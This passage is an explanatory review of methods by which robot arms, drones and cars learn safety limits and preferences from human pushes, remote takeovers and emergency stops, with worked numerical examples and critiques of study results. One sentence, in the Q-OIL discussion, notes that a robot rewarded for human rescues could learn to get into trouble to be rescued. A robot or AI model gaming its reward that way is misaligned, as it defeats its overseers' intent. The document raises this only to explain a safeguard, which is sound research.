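Losey and colleagues' remedy is to assume that each push is meant to correct one feature. The robot puts all its features on a common scale, finds the one that changed the most, and updates only that feature's weight. If a push changes height by 0.3 and tilt by 0.1, the robot learns about height and ignores the tilt. The person can still correct the tilt with another push.

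They first compared the two rules in simulation. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the rules gave identical results. They then simulated a person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to accidentally pull it toward their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time.

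A study with 12 people gave mixed results. In one task, the robot carried the cup too high but at the right angle. In the other, both the height and the angle were wrong. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using.

| | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Final result for angle | Better with one at a time | Better with one at a time |
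| Final result for height | Worse with one at a time | Better with one at a time |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one at a time | Fewer with one at a time |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants felt they had less to undo with the one-at-a-time rule, but did not rate themselves as more successful at teaching the task. The worse result for height may come from pushes that tilted the cup more than they lowered it. If a push meant to lower the cup changes tilt by 0.3 and height by 0.2, the one-at-a-time rule updates only the weight for tilt. Updating every weight would at least teach the robot something about height.

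### When no known feature explains the push

A more serious problem arises when the person cares about something outside the robot's hypothesis space. For example, if the robot measures only the cup's height and someone twists the gripper to keep the cup upright, the robot will wrongly learn a preference about height from any accidental change in height.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate how well its features explain each push. They assume that people don't waste effort. The robot calculates the smallest push *u*\* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push *u*. Its confidence is

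*β* = *k* / (2*λ*(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u*\*‖²)),

where *k* is the number of directions in which the person can push and *λ* is a constant for the cost of effort.

For example, suppose the only known feature is height and someone pushes with 6 newtons downward and 8 newtons sideways. A purely downward push of 6 newtons would have lowered the cup just as much, so the difference in the formula is (36 + 64) − 36 = 64. If the sideways force had been only 1 newton, the difference would have been 1 and the confidence 64 times as high. A large sideways force suggests the person was trying to do something other than lower the cup.

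The robot then multiplies the usual weight change by a number between 0 and 1, which is lower when confidence is low. To calibrate this number, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people. They had told these people what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain.

Another 12 people then corrected the arm in four tasks. In the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating confidence brought its motion significantly closer to the desired one than learning fully from every push. In the other two, it made no significant difference. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes, but did not feel that the robot understood the task better or completed it more correctly. This is to be expected, since a robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing but still does not learn what the person meant. If the robot does not tell the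 person that it ignored the push, they may wrongly believe they have taught it a limit.

The estimate can also be wrong when a known feature happens to change along with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues saw this with full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided a cup away from their own bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. Some paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the cup should be kept away from the laptop. It would then have avoided the laptop but still carried coffee close to the person. Paths that did not stay clear of the laptop lowered the robot's confidence, so varied examples help expose this kind of mistake.

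### Teaching the missing feature

The robot can ask the person to teach it the feature it lacks, rather than ignore the push. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) proposes a new kind of physical guidance for this, called a feature trace. To teach the feature "closeness to a laptop", the person places the gripper above the laptop and leads it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from different heights.

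The robot assumes that the feature is close to 1 at the start of each trace, close to 0 at the end, and falls steadily in between. It trains a small neural network φ on pairs of positions from the traces. The probability that position *s* has a higher value than position *s*′ is

*P*(*s* > *s*′) = e^φ(*s*) / (e^φ(*s*) + e^φ(*s*′)).

This allows for some wobble in the person's movement. It also gets a lot of data from little guidance, since a trace with 20 recorded positions contains 190 ordered pairs. To put the traces on the same scale, the method also trains the network to give all the starting points the same value, and to do the same for all the end points.

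The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain, updates the new weight and replans.

In tests with a real arm and an expert teacher, this approach needed less human input than a method that learned from full demonstrations without predefined features, and the weights it learned worked better in new places. The team's study with people new to the method was in simulation, so it gives little evidence of how tiring it is to guide a real arm this way. A longer version of the work, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a setting in which the person teaches every feature separately before the robot learns how to combine them.

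Bobu and colleagues note that some features, such as slowing down near objects, are harder to convey with traces because it is less obvious which movements would be informative. The network also had trouble learning from positions and angles together, because the two often changed at the same time in the traces, so the team trained it on one or the other. A trace has to begin where the feature is strongest, which for a safety constraint is usually the most dangerous place, so the mug should be empty.

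### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

Traces can still be ambiguous about which object matters. If a cup stands next to the laptop, every movement away from the laptop also moves away from the cup. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) addresses this by having the robot replay the same motion while the person, wearing an extended-reality headset, moves virtual objects until the motion is acceptable. The robot's path, speed and posture stay the same, so the person's approval must be due to the moved object.

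They tested this on a laptop with a harmless cup beside it. When trained on traces in which the robot moved, none of the models learned that the laptop was the object to avoid. They all marked the area where the laptop and cup had originally stood, which would not help after someone moved the laptop. When trained on traces in which the laptop moved, one model learned a region close to the correct one. This model received the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving an object had the same effect on its input as moving the gripper the other way. Two models that had to infer these relations from a graph of the scene marked too wide an area, and the original feature-trace method could not connect the feature to the laptop.

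A virtual scene also lets people express conditional rules. Ngui and colleagues tried to teach a robot to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. They gave ordinary traces with an open cup and "no preference" traces with a closed one. The graph models did better, with almost no error for the closed cup. The original feature-trace method learned the same rule for both cups because its input did not include whether the cup was open.

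These results are promising for rules about particular objects, but Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves. They have not yet tested whether other people would think to move the laptop or find it easier than pushing the arm. Editing the scene is also less suitable for limits on the robot's own motion, such as its speed or posture.

### Who gets corrected, and when

Learning from corrections depends on people pushing the robot when it is wrong and leaving it alone when it is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested whether people do this. Sixty participants each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put colored shapes into matching holes. For half of the participants, the arm's planned motion would have succeeded in 25 percent of trials, and for the other half in 75 percent.

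The arm also moved in one of three ways. Direct motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the path so that an observer could tell early which hole the arm was heading for, and illegible motion first headed toward a wrong hole. Each combination of competence and motion had ten participants. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following preset paths.

| | 25% of plans would succeed | 75% of plans would succeed |
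|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the correction, direct motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |

People corrected the better robot sooner, and sometimes without need, but let the worse robot get closer to failure. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot and so correct it later and less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue probably does not explain the missed failures, since people missed more of them in the first half of the session than in the second.

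This matters for any robot that takes a lack of correction as approval. The rates in the table imply that about 26 percent of the motions people left alone would have failed with the worse robot, but only about 1 percent with the better one. The paper gives 4.1 and 7.1 percent, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. On either set of figures, some uncorrected motions were failures. But a misplaced shape is a mild failure, and people may watch more closely when a mistake could hurt someone.

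Legible motion did not significantly improve people's judgment of when to step in, although a study with groups of ten could easily miss a modest effect. More forceful corrections tended to be more precise, but the link was weak, so robots should not be designed to treat a hard push as an accurate one.

The timing of a push may also contain information. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, analyzed 3,585 corrections from the same project. They report 120 participants, while the earlier paper reports 60. They trained a model to predict when a person would intervene from seven properties of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the correct hole. This model predicted the timing better than one based only on the path's efficiency.

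They then combined timing with where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it. For corrections in the first 90 percent of the path, this located the person's intended goal better than place and direction alone. Timing didn't help once they included later corrections, or when the robot already had the position where the person let go.

Most corrections in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) were late. The analysis uses only the 876 made in the first 90 percent of the path. A correction in the last tenth can still fix where a block is placed, but by then the robot may already have carried a mug over a laptop.

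Wang and Fitzgerald turn each correction into two sets of comparisons. They assume that the robot's behavior got worse from each moment to the next until the person stepped in, and that the corrected path is better, point by point, than the one the robot had planned. Comparisons from before the push were best for predicting how soon a person would intervene, with an average error of about a second. Those from after the push were better for identifying the goal. A model that used both sets did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

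A robot that had this prediction could slow down or ask for help before the person has to reach for it. So far, Wang and Fitzgerald have tested the model only on recorded corrections and have not used it to control a robot.

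## Turning the direction of a push into a hard limit

A robot that learns feature weights from pushes may still carry a mug over a laptop if going around it scores badly enough on other features. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie and colleagues use pushes to learn a hard limit instead. Their method uses only the direction of a push, not its strength. Each push rules out some of the limits the person might have in mind, and the robot acts on one of those that remain.

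### Planning within a limit

The method is for robots that use model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller uses a model of the robot to predict where different sequences of commands would lead. Among the sequences that stay within the limits, it picks the one that best meets its objective, carries out only the first command, and then plans again from the robot's new state. In one of Xie and colleagues' tasks, the controller planned two seconds ahead and replanned every tenth of a second, so a newly learned limit could take effect almost immediately.

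The limit is a weighted sum of features,

*g* = φ₀ + *θ*₁φ₁ + *θ*₂φ₂ + … + *θ*ᵣφᵣ,

and a plan is safe as long as *g* stays below zero. As in Losey and colleagues' method, the robot learns only the weights *θ*. The feature φ₀ has a fixed weight of 1, because otherwise doubling every weight would give the same limit.

To stay within the limit, the controller minimizes

*B* = *J* − *γ* ln(−*g*),

where *J* is the cost of the task and *γ* is a positive number. As *g* rises toward zero, the second term grows without bound, so no saving in cost can make it worthwhile to cross the limit. A larger *γ* keeps the robot farther inside. The limit still applies only to the plan, and the real arm may cross it if the model predicts its motion badly.

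### What one push rules out

Xie and colleagues assume that people's pushes point, on average, in a direction that would lower *B* if the robot knew the true limit. They also assume that people push while the robot is still within that limit, since correcting a car after it has crashed is useless.

Suppose a mug must stay a minimum distance from a laptop. The person wants that minimum to be 30 centimeters, but the robot has only a range of 0 to 40, so it starts with an estimate of 20. As the mug approaches the laptop, the robot's next planned position for it is 32 centimeters away, and the person pushes it back.

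The push rules out any limit below 20 centimeters, because with a lower limit the robot's plan would already be more cautious than necessary and the person would have no reason to push the mug away. The robot also assumes that its planned position is still safe, so it rules out everything above 32. It then moves its guess to 26 centimeters, the middle of the remaining range. A second push away from the laptop, at 34 centimeters, rules out everything below 26 and moves the guess to 29. A third moves it to 30.5, slightly more than the person needs.

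With several weights, each possible limit is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If *a* is the push, expressed as a change in the robot's commands, the limits that remain are those for which

*a* · ∇*B* ≤ 0 and *g* < 0,

where ∇*B* is the direction in which *B* increases fastest. For a given push and plan, both conditions reduce to linear inequalities in the weights. With two weights, the robot starts with a rectangle of possibilities and each push cuts it along straight lines.

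One of these lines always passes through the robot's current guess. The robot chose its plan to minimize *B* for that guess, so no small push could lower *B* further, and *a* · ∇*B* is zero there. A cut through a guess near the edge of the region might remove only a sliver, so the robot fits the largest possible ellipse inside the region and uses the ellipse's center as the next guess. The center of mass would also work, but it is much harder to compute.

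### Why the method ignores strength

Pushing twice as hard doubles *a* · ∇*B* but does not change its sign, so a tap and a shove in the same direction produce the same cut. The push can also point anywhere within 90 degrees of the best direction, so half of all possible directions are valid, however close the robot already is to the right behavior.

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2022), in *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, had already used the direction of people's corrections to learn a robot's objective rather than a safety constraint. They argue that methods that also use a correction's strength require people to choose that strength carefully. In a simulated test in the paper's 2020 version, corrections of size 0.00125 made such methods overshoot and become unstable, while corrections of size 0.0008 made them learn slowly. Few people could control the force of a push that finely.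 The directional method learned the correct objective in both cases.

However, the strength of a push can also be informative. Someone who shoves a mug across the table may want a much larger distance than someone who nudges it, but the robot makes the same cut for both. Ignoring strength also does not solve the problem of accidental tilting, because the direction of a correction to a robot arm includes rotation as well as movement.

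### A bound on the number of corrections

Each cut removes a substantial part of the hypothesis space, but if every push is valid, none of them removes the limits that would satisfy the person. The remaining region can't become smaller than this set of acceptable limits, so the robot must find one of them after a finite number of corrections. If the acceptable limits contain a ball of radius *ρ*, and the hypothesis space starts with volume *V*, the maximum number is

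*K* = ln(*τρ*ʳ / *V*) / ln(1 − 1/*r*),

rounded up. Here *r* is the number of weights and *τ* is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *r* dimensions. The formula relies on a result that each cut leaves at most 1 − 1/*r* of the volume.

Xie and colleagues test this on a simulated pendulum, a rod that a motor must swing up and balance upright. The limit is 0.6 × angle + speed < 3, so the rod's maximum allowed speed falls as it gets farther from hanging straight down. The robot has to learn the two weights, 0.6 and 1, to within 0.02, given only that each lies between −6 and 2. A simulated teacher, programmed with the limit, sometimes corrects the pendulum when it gets close to breaking it.

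The starting region is a square with an area of 8 × 8 = 64, and in two dimensions *τ* is π. With each cut leaving at most half, the formula gives

ln(π × 0.02² / 64) / ln(1/2) = 15.6,

or 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues give 17.28, which is the value without π.

Neither number is a guarantee, because a cut in two dimensions can leave more than half of the region. If the region is a triangle, for example, a cut through the center parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area. If every cut left that much, the maximum would be 19 corrections. In ten simulated runs, the robot always learned the weights within 17 corrections.

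The bound is much less useful with many weights. A simulated drone in the same paper has 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. Even if the acceptable limits contained a ball of radius 10, the formula would give a maximum of about 1,200 corrections. People needed only about 16 in practice, but a bound of 1,200 would not reassure someone deciding whether to keep pushing.

### Noticing that the true limit is missing

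The robot's starting range may not include the true limit. If the person in the mug example wants 50 centimeters and the robot considers only 0 to 40, pushes at a safe distance will move its guess from 20 to 30, then 35, then 37.5, and so on toward 40. Xie and colleagues prove that whenever the acceptable weights lie outside the starting range, the remaining region shrinks to zero volume at the edge of that range. The method therefore reports a failure if the guess is very close to an edge after the maximum number of corrections.

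They tested this on the pendulum by limiting the weights to between −1 and 0.8, which excluded the true weight of 1. The guesses moved steadily toward the edge, and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

The proof behind this check assumes that the robot has the right features and that only the range of weights is too narrow. If the robot lacks the relevant feature, the person's pushes may seem to contradict each other, and the remaining region could shrink to nothing in the middle of the range, where the check would not detect it. Bobu and colleagues' estimate of how well the known features explain a push suits that problem better. The check also runs only after *K* corrections, and with 20 weights nobody would push the robot that many times.

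### Comparison with methods that use strength

Xie and colleagues found few existing methods for learning safety constraints from human feedback, so they adapted two other methods for comparison on the pendulum. The first, gradient matching, treats both the direction and the strength of a correction as exact information about how *B* should change. Over 50 runs, it needed an average of 240.38 corrections to learn the weights to within 0.02, compared with 11.76 for the directional method.

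Much of this gap may come from the settings. The gradient-matching method used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.02, which usually changes each weight by no more than about 0.02 per step. If it started from the same guess as the directional method, one weight had to move from −2 to 1, which would take about 150 of the more than 160 steps in its best run. A higher learning rate might have reduced the difference considerably, so the result is only weak evidence that strength is unhelpful.

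The other method ignores the direction of each correction and treats it only as a sign that the robot is near the limit. It learned the wrong weights when the simulated teacher intervened far from the limit, while the directional method remained accurate. This is a more useful result for a home, where a careful person may push a mug aside long before it reaches the laptop.

Choosing the center of the region mattered less than the theory might suggest. A robot that guessed at random from the remaining region needed 11.88 corrections on average, although the number varied more between runs and the calculation took about 25 percent longer.

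### Tests with people

Fifteen students at Arizona State University used the method in two simulation games and on a real robot arm. In the games, they taught a drone to fly through a narrow gate and an arm to pass its gripper through a slot. They corrected both by pressing keys such as "left" or "up", so only the test on the real arm involved pushing.

The controllers knew roughly how far ahead the gate or slot was, but not its exact position or size. The drone's 20 features were bumps spread evenly across the possible heights and sideways positions, each with its highest value at one point. The drone could form a boundary of almost any smooth shape by adding the bumps with different weights. Both robots began with a limit so strict that they would not approach the opening, and people's corrections gradually let them through.

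A drone trial succeeded if the drone flew through the gate and reached its targets six times in a row. In both games, a trial failed if the person gave more than 25 corrections or gave up.

Participants taught the real arm to pour water safely into a sink while moving past it. The robot learned limits on the height and tilt of the watering pot, because the researchers found it hard to define a limit on the water itself. When a person touched the arm, its motors stopped resisting, and the robot used the change in the gripper's position and angle as the correction. The pot's nozzle stayed sealed until the person was satisfied with the teaching. The researchers then opened it and weighed the water that landed in the sink. A trial succeeded if the sink caught more than 50 grams.

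| Test | How people gave corrections | Trials | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone game | Keyboard | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm game | Keyboard | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring with a real arm | Pushing | 75 | 84.0% | 6.88 |

These are good results for people who were new to the method, and seven pushes is a reasonable amount of work for a limit that a household will use every day. However, the pouring test only measured whether enough water reached the sink, so a robot could pour 60 grams into the sink, spill 20 on the floor and still pass. The researchers also did not ask participants how tiring or frustrating the teaching was.

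The numbers also don't show that pushing is more efficient than using a keyboard. Xie and colleagues suggest that people could see the real arm's motion better than a simulated one, and that more limits would have worked for pouring than for passing through a slot. The pouring trials allowed only 15 corrections, so a trial that needed 20 would have counted as a failure there but as a success in the games.

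They attribute the slightly lower success rate on the real arm partly to participants' inexperience. Most had never operated robot hardware, and some of their corrections were too cautious to be effective. Noisy measurements and a possible delay between the push and the robot's recorded position may also have contributed.

### A drone that learned one edge of a gate

The drone's learned limit matched the top edge of the gate but not the bottom one. The drone started low, and all three of its targets were higher than the gate, so it was always climbing when it reached the opening. People mostly corrected it near the top edge, so it had almost no evidence about the bottom edge.

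This did not affect the success rate, because the test used the same three targets as the teaching. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if given a target below the gate. They suggest adding lower targets during teaching so that people also correct the drone near the bottom edge.

The bound on corrections does not help here, because it assumes the person keeps correcting the robot until its limit is acceptable. In practice, people stop when they are satisfied with the motions they have seen. If a robot always brings the mug from the kitchen side of the table, its owner may teach it to avoid the near edge of the laptop and never discover that it would cross the far edge on the way back. A person teaching a limit therefore has to make the robot approach the forbidden area from several directions, including ones it rarely uses.

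### Mistaken pushes

Xie and colleagues found that mistaken corrections were the main cause of failure in their user studies. In one failed drone trial, a participant pressed "up" by mistake at the beginning and could not correct the drone's motion afterward.

Each push permanently rules out part of the range, so one mistaken push can exclude the correct distance. Suppose the robot estimates that the mug must stay 20 centimeters from the laptop, and someone accidentally bumps the mug closer. The robot rules out everything above 20, including the 30 centimeters the person wants. If the person then keeps pushing the mug away, the estimate will move from 10 to 15 to 17.5, but it will never pass 20. The check for a missing limit will not detect the problem, because 20 is in the middle of the original range. The robot will settle on an unsafe distance without any warning.

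A push for an unrelated reason, such as moving the arm to reach a plate, can do the same damage. An accidental push away from the laptop can make the robot keep a needlessly large distance, which is inconvenient but safe, while one toward it can permanently remove the safe limits.

The assumption that a push is right on average offers little protection against a mistaken push. Xie and colleagues write that averaging several corrections can reduce the effect of mistakes, but their algorithm makes a new cut after each correction instead of averaging several.

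### Late pushes and emergency stops

During teaching, a person can stop the robot if it leaves the safe area and restart it from a safe position. Xie and colleagues treat all motion before such a stop as safe. This assumption lets each push rule out limits that are too strict as well as those that are too loose, but it requires people to notice danger and react in time.

If the person in the mug example reacts late and pushes the mug away at 26 centimeters, the robot concludes that 26 is still safe. It rules out every limit above 26, including the true limit of 30, and no later push can reverse this. Late reactions therefore teach the robot to go closer than it should. In this simple case, the robot could avoid the error by not assuming that its position was safe when it was pushed. This doesn't work in general, because the rule for interpreting the direction of a push relies on the same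 assumption.

People may well push late, since most corrections in Wang, Wang and colleagues' shape-matching study came near the end of the robot's path. Participants in the drone game could see the drone's planned path as a red curve, which made it easier to intervene early. A person standing beside a real arm would need a similar display to know where the arm is about to go.

The method has an advantage when people fail to react, because it learns only from corrections. If someone overlooks a dangerous motion, the robot misses a chance to learn but does not treat the motion as approved.

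It also learns nothing from the emergency stop itself, even though a stop is strong evidence that the robot has gone too far. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead asks people only to stop the robot when its motion becomes unsafe. It uses these stops to build a warning system that should flag a chosen fraction of the robot's future errors. Stopping a robot is easier than steering it to safety, but a stop doesn't show which way the robot should have gone.

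### Tolerating mistakes

Xie and colleagues propose two remedies in their 2024 paper but do not test them. One is to loosen the condition for each cut a little, so that a push in a slightly wrong direction does not remove the true limit. This would probably not help with a push in the opposite direction. The other is to use statistics to discard mistaken corrections before making a cut.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later developed a third approach, in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, for a robot that learns its objective from people's choices between two motions. They prove that if the robot accepts every answer as correct, a single false one permanently rules out the person's true objective. They therefore have the robot collect answers in batches and count each answer as a vote for every objective consistent with it. If the designers expect at most two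 wrong answers out of ten, the robot keeps every objective with at least eight votes. The true objective then survives as long as no more than two answers are wrong, and the robot doesn't need to identify which ones.

The same idea could apply to pushes. Suppose the robot assumes a limit of 20 centimeters, and a person pushes the mug away from the laptop twice and bumps it toward the laptop once. No distance above or below 20 centimeters agrees with all three pushes, but the larger distances agree with two. A robot that required agreement with only two pushes would keep those larger distances, including the true limit.

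In simulated tasks, Xie and colleagues found that batch voting did about as well as existing methods or better when all the answers were correct, and much better when many were wrong. They did not test it on pushes or safety constraints. Weaker cuts would require more corrections, and designers would have to estimate in advance how often people make mistakes. Waiting for a full batch is also a problem when someone pushes a robot to stop it from spilling tea on a laptop. The robot would have to give way to each push immediately, even if it updated its limit later.

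Ngui and colleagues describe StROL, which uses stability analysis to make a robot's learning from individual pushes less sensitive to noisy and imperfect corrections. But StROL learns feature weights rather than hard limits.

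## Taking over by remote control and stopping the robot

A person has to stand within arm's reach to push a robot. From farther away, they can take over with a 3D mouse or controller and steer the robot until the danger has passed, or stop it.

### The takeover loop

Suppose a robot arm has learned to carry a mug by copying demonstrations, and its owner is watching it work. The owner does nothing while the motion looks safe. If the mug heads toward a laptop, the owner takes over by remote control, steers the mug to a safe place and hands control back. The robot records the owner's commands. After several runs, it retrains on the original demonstrations and the new recordings together, and the owner watches it again in the same way.

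Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) developed this loop for self-driving cars in *HG-DAgger*. They adapted an older method, DAgger, which switches control between the person and the robot at random. The person has to keep giving the right commands even when the car isn't following them, and people steer worse when a vehicle doesn't respond. In HG-DAgger, or "human-gated" DAgger, the person chooses when to take over and then has sole control until they hand it back.

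The researchers had a car weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same 10,000 recorded commands and added at most 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or plain copying, measured by how often the car crashed or left the road. The team also tested a real car among simulated obstacles. Its driver took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button.

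The robot learns a warning threshold instead of directly learning which situations the person considers safe, which Kelly and colleagues call the "permitted set". The method trains several neural networks on the same task and measures how much their commands disagree, which the researchers call doubt. The threshold is the average doubt at the last quarter of the takeovers. High doubt mostly means a situation is unfamiliar, so doubt could be very low when a robot carries a mug over a laptop if it has often done so before.

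### What a takeover can teach

HG-DAgger treats a takeover as an example of good steering, but the takeover's timing also suggests that something had been going wrong just before. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a method called RLIF penalizes the robot at the moment a person takes over. The robot then uses reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error to earn more reward. Because RLIF relies on the timing, the person's steering does not have to be close to perfect.

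The steering itself is evidence that one action was better than another. HIL-SERL, another reinforcement-learning method, stores the person's commands both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), uses both the steering and the timing of each takeover. It learns from the person's commands and separately labels the stretch of robot motion before each takeover, so that training can treat that stretch differently from the rest.

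For a safety constraint, the most useful information is which region the person wanted the robot to avoid. This is also the hardest to obtain, since a takeover marks only one point. If a person takes over while the robot is carrying a mug over a laptop, the robot has to infer how far the region extends and whether it depends on the laptop, the mug or the speed. A robot that learns only from when the person took over and how they steered may stop carrying mugs over laptops, but it has no explicit limit that a safety filter could enforce.

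### What a stop can teach

Stopping the robot marks a single state as unsafe. The warning system in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* turns a collection of such states, often from simulated runs, into a region to avoid. It treats a new state as suspect if it lies within some distance *r* of one of them.

To choose *r*, the method measures how far each recorded stop is from its nearest neighbor among the other stops, and sorts these distances. With *N* stops, a region that should contain a fraction 1 − *ε* of future unsafe states uses the distance in position

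*k* = (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*),

rounded up. With 25 stops and a target of 90 percent, *k* is 23.4, so *r* is the 24th shortest distance. With fewer than nine stops, *k* would be larger than *N*, and the method could reach 90 percent only by treating every state as suspect.

The guarantee limits missed warnings but not false alarms. If the stops are far apart, *r* will be large and the robot will avoid many harmless places. The guarantee also applies only if the robot behaves as it did when people were watching and starts in similar conditions. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* used the region to make a quadcopter switch to a backup mode, which steered it toward states from earlier safe flights. In 30 real flights across six navigation tasks, this made the quadcopter safer.

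Stopping a real robot can also cause harm. An arm that halts abruptly may spill hot tea, and a walking robot may fall over. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) therefore trains one program to bring a humanoid to rest and another to estimate whether that is still possible. Ending a simulated run avoids this problem, so simulation is better for collecting many stops.

### How reaction delay moves the boundary

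Late pushes can teach a robot to go too close, and so can late takeovers. Say a mug is moving straight toward a laptop at 0.5 meters per second, and its owner wants it to stay at least 50 centimeters away. They see it cross that distance and take control 0.6 seconds later. By then it has traveled

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 meters,

so the takeover begins 20 centimeters from the laptop. A robot that treated this point as the boundary would learn a limit that is 30 centimeters too close.

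At 0.1 meters per second, the same delay moves the boundary by only 6 centimeters, so slowing the robot during teaching is a simple way to get a more accurate limit. The robot could also add the missing distance back, but only if the delay is known. *Robot Learning on the Job* reports an average reaction time of 2 seconds for its operator, or about 15 robot actions. At 0.5 meters per second, a mug would travel a meter in that time.

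Stops have the same problem. The conformal method predicts where people would stop the robot, so if they always stop it late, the method's warnings will be late too. People can compensate by stopping the robot when a collision merely looks likely, or by going back through a recording and marking a moment several steps earlier.

Treating everything shortly before a takeover as unsafe is too strict. If the robot treats the last 2 seconds as unsafe but the person reacted in 0.6, it will reject 70 centimeters of acceptable path. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) treated all 30 time steps before each takeover in a driving simulator as unsafe, and the resulting policy performed poorly.

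They instead ask people to rate the delay afterward on a four-point scale. A 1 means the car had made a minor mistake, a 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps, a 3 that it needed immediate rescue, and a 4 that the rescue came too late. The method then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover rated 3 must have been worse than one in which someone watching for mistakes at level 3 or below did not step in. Many such comparisons help identify which actions caused the trouble.

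On a simulated highway with human supervisors, the car trained this way crashed or left the road in 34 percent of runs, compared with 85 percent for HG-DAgger. Part of the improvement came from extra recordings of the car driving without supervision; without them, the rate was 50 percent. The rate was 58 percent when the researchers replaced people's ratings with the delay they had asked people to aim for, so even rough ratings are worth collecting.

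Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of delay directly by training a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from either prompt or late takeovers. Training on late takeovers gave a lower average reward (3,343 compared with 4,165) and about three times as many early terminations. Late takeovers provide examples of how to recover from trouble, but few of how to avoid it.

### How good people's takeovers are

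Training a robot to copy human takeovers assumes that people steer better than the robot. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people familiar with teleoperation. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks and took over with a 3D mouse, which produced about 2,000 trajectories. The researchers had separately trained a program to do each task well, and used it to estimate how quickly each action would lead to success.

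The human action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections, so a robot that copied every correction would often replace its own action with one that was no better. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up farther from completing the task than when the person took control. People also did worse during takeovers than in full demonstrations, perhaps because they had to start from the awkward position the robot had reached.

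Another problem with copying is that people may solve a task differently from the robot. If the robot has learned to pass a laptop on the left and its owner always steers it to the right, averaging the two will take it over the laptop.

However, these figures measure progress on the task, not safety. Pulling a mug back from a laptop would count as lost progress even if it prevented an accident. The results give good reason not to treat a person's exact steering as ideal, but they do not show that people steer badly in an emergency.

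The timing of takeovers is also hard to interpret. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's action at the moment of a takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. Takeovers differed from other moments in that the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. A model based on this pattern identified 60.6 percent of takeovers, compared with 44.9 percent for one based on single bad actions. Still, only 17.5 percent of the moments the first model flagged were real takeovers.

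Nothing in these tasks was dangerous, so people had few reasons to step in except failure or slow progress. A supervisor at home will also take over when a robot stalls. If it happens to stall beside the sink, a method that treats every takeover as a warning of danger could learn that the sink is off limits. Asking the person why they took over would be an easy way to avoid this mistake.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' *Q-OIL* method treats takeovers as suggestions. It gives the robot a bonus for the person's actions during a takeover, but the robot still learns from whether it completes the task. The method keeps the bonus from spreading to the moments before the takeover, because otherwise the robot could learn to get into trouble to be rescued. In ten trials of pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, a two-armed robot trained this way succeeded seven times, compared with three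 times using a method that combined reinforcement learning with direct copying. The bonus makes some actions more attractive but does not forbid any, so the method would not by itself teach a safety constraint.

### Treating a takeover as a comparison

A robot can also learn from a takeover that the person's action was better than its own, though not necessarily the best possible. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a system that predicts where the robot will go over the next second and displays the path, so the person can step in before the robot reaches danger. After a takeover, the robot learns to prefer the person's action both at its current position and at the next few predicted ones.

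If someone steers a mug left when it is 40 centimeters from a laptop, the robot also learns to prefer going left at 35 and 30 centimeters. This gives it evidence about dangerous places without having to visit them. But the person never showed what they would do at those distances, and much closer to the laptop it might be better to back away. Cai and colleagues prove that extending the comparison further covers more risky positions but also adds more wrong answers. Extending it by four steps worked best in their driving tests.

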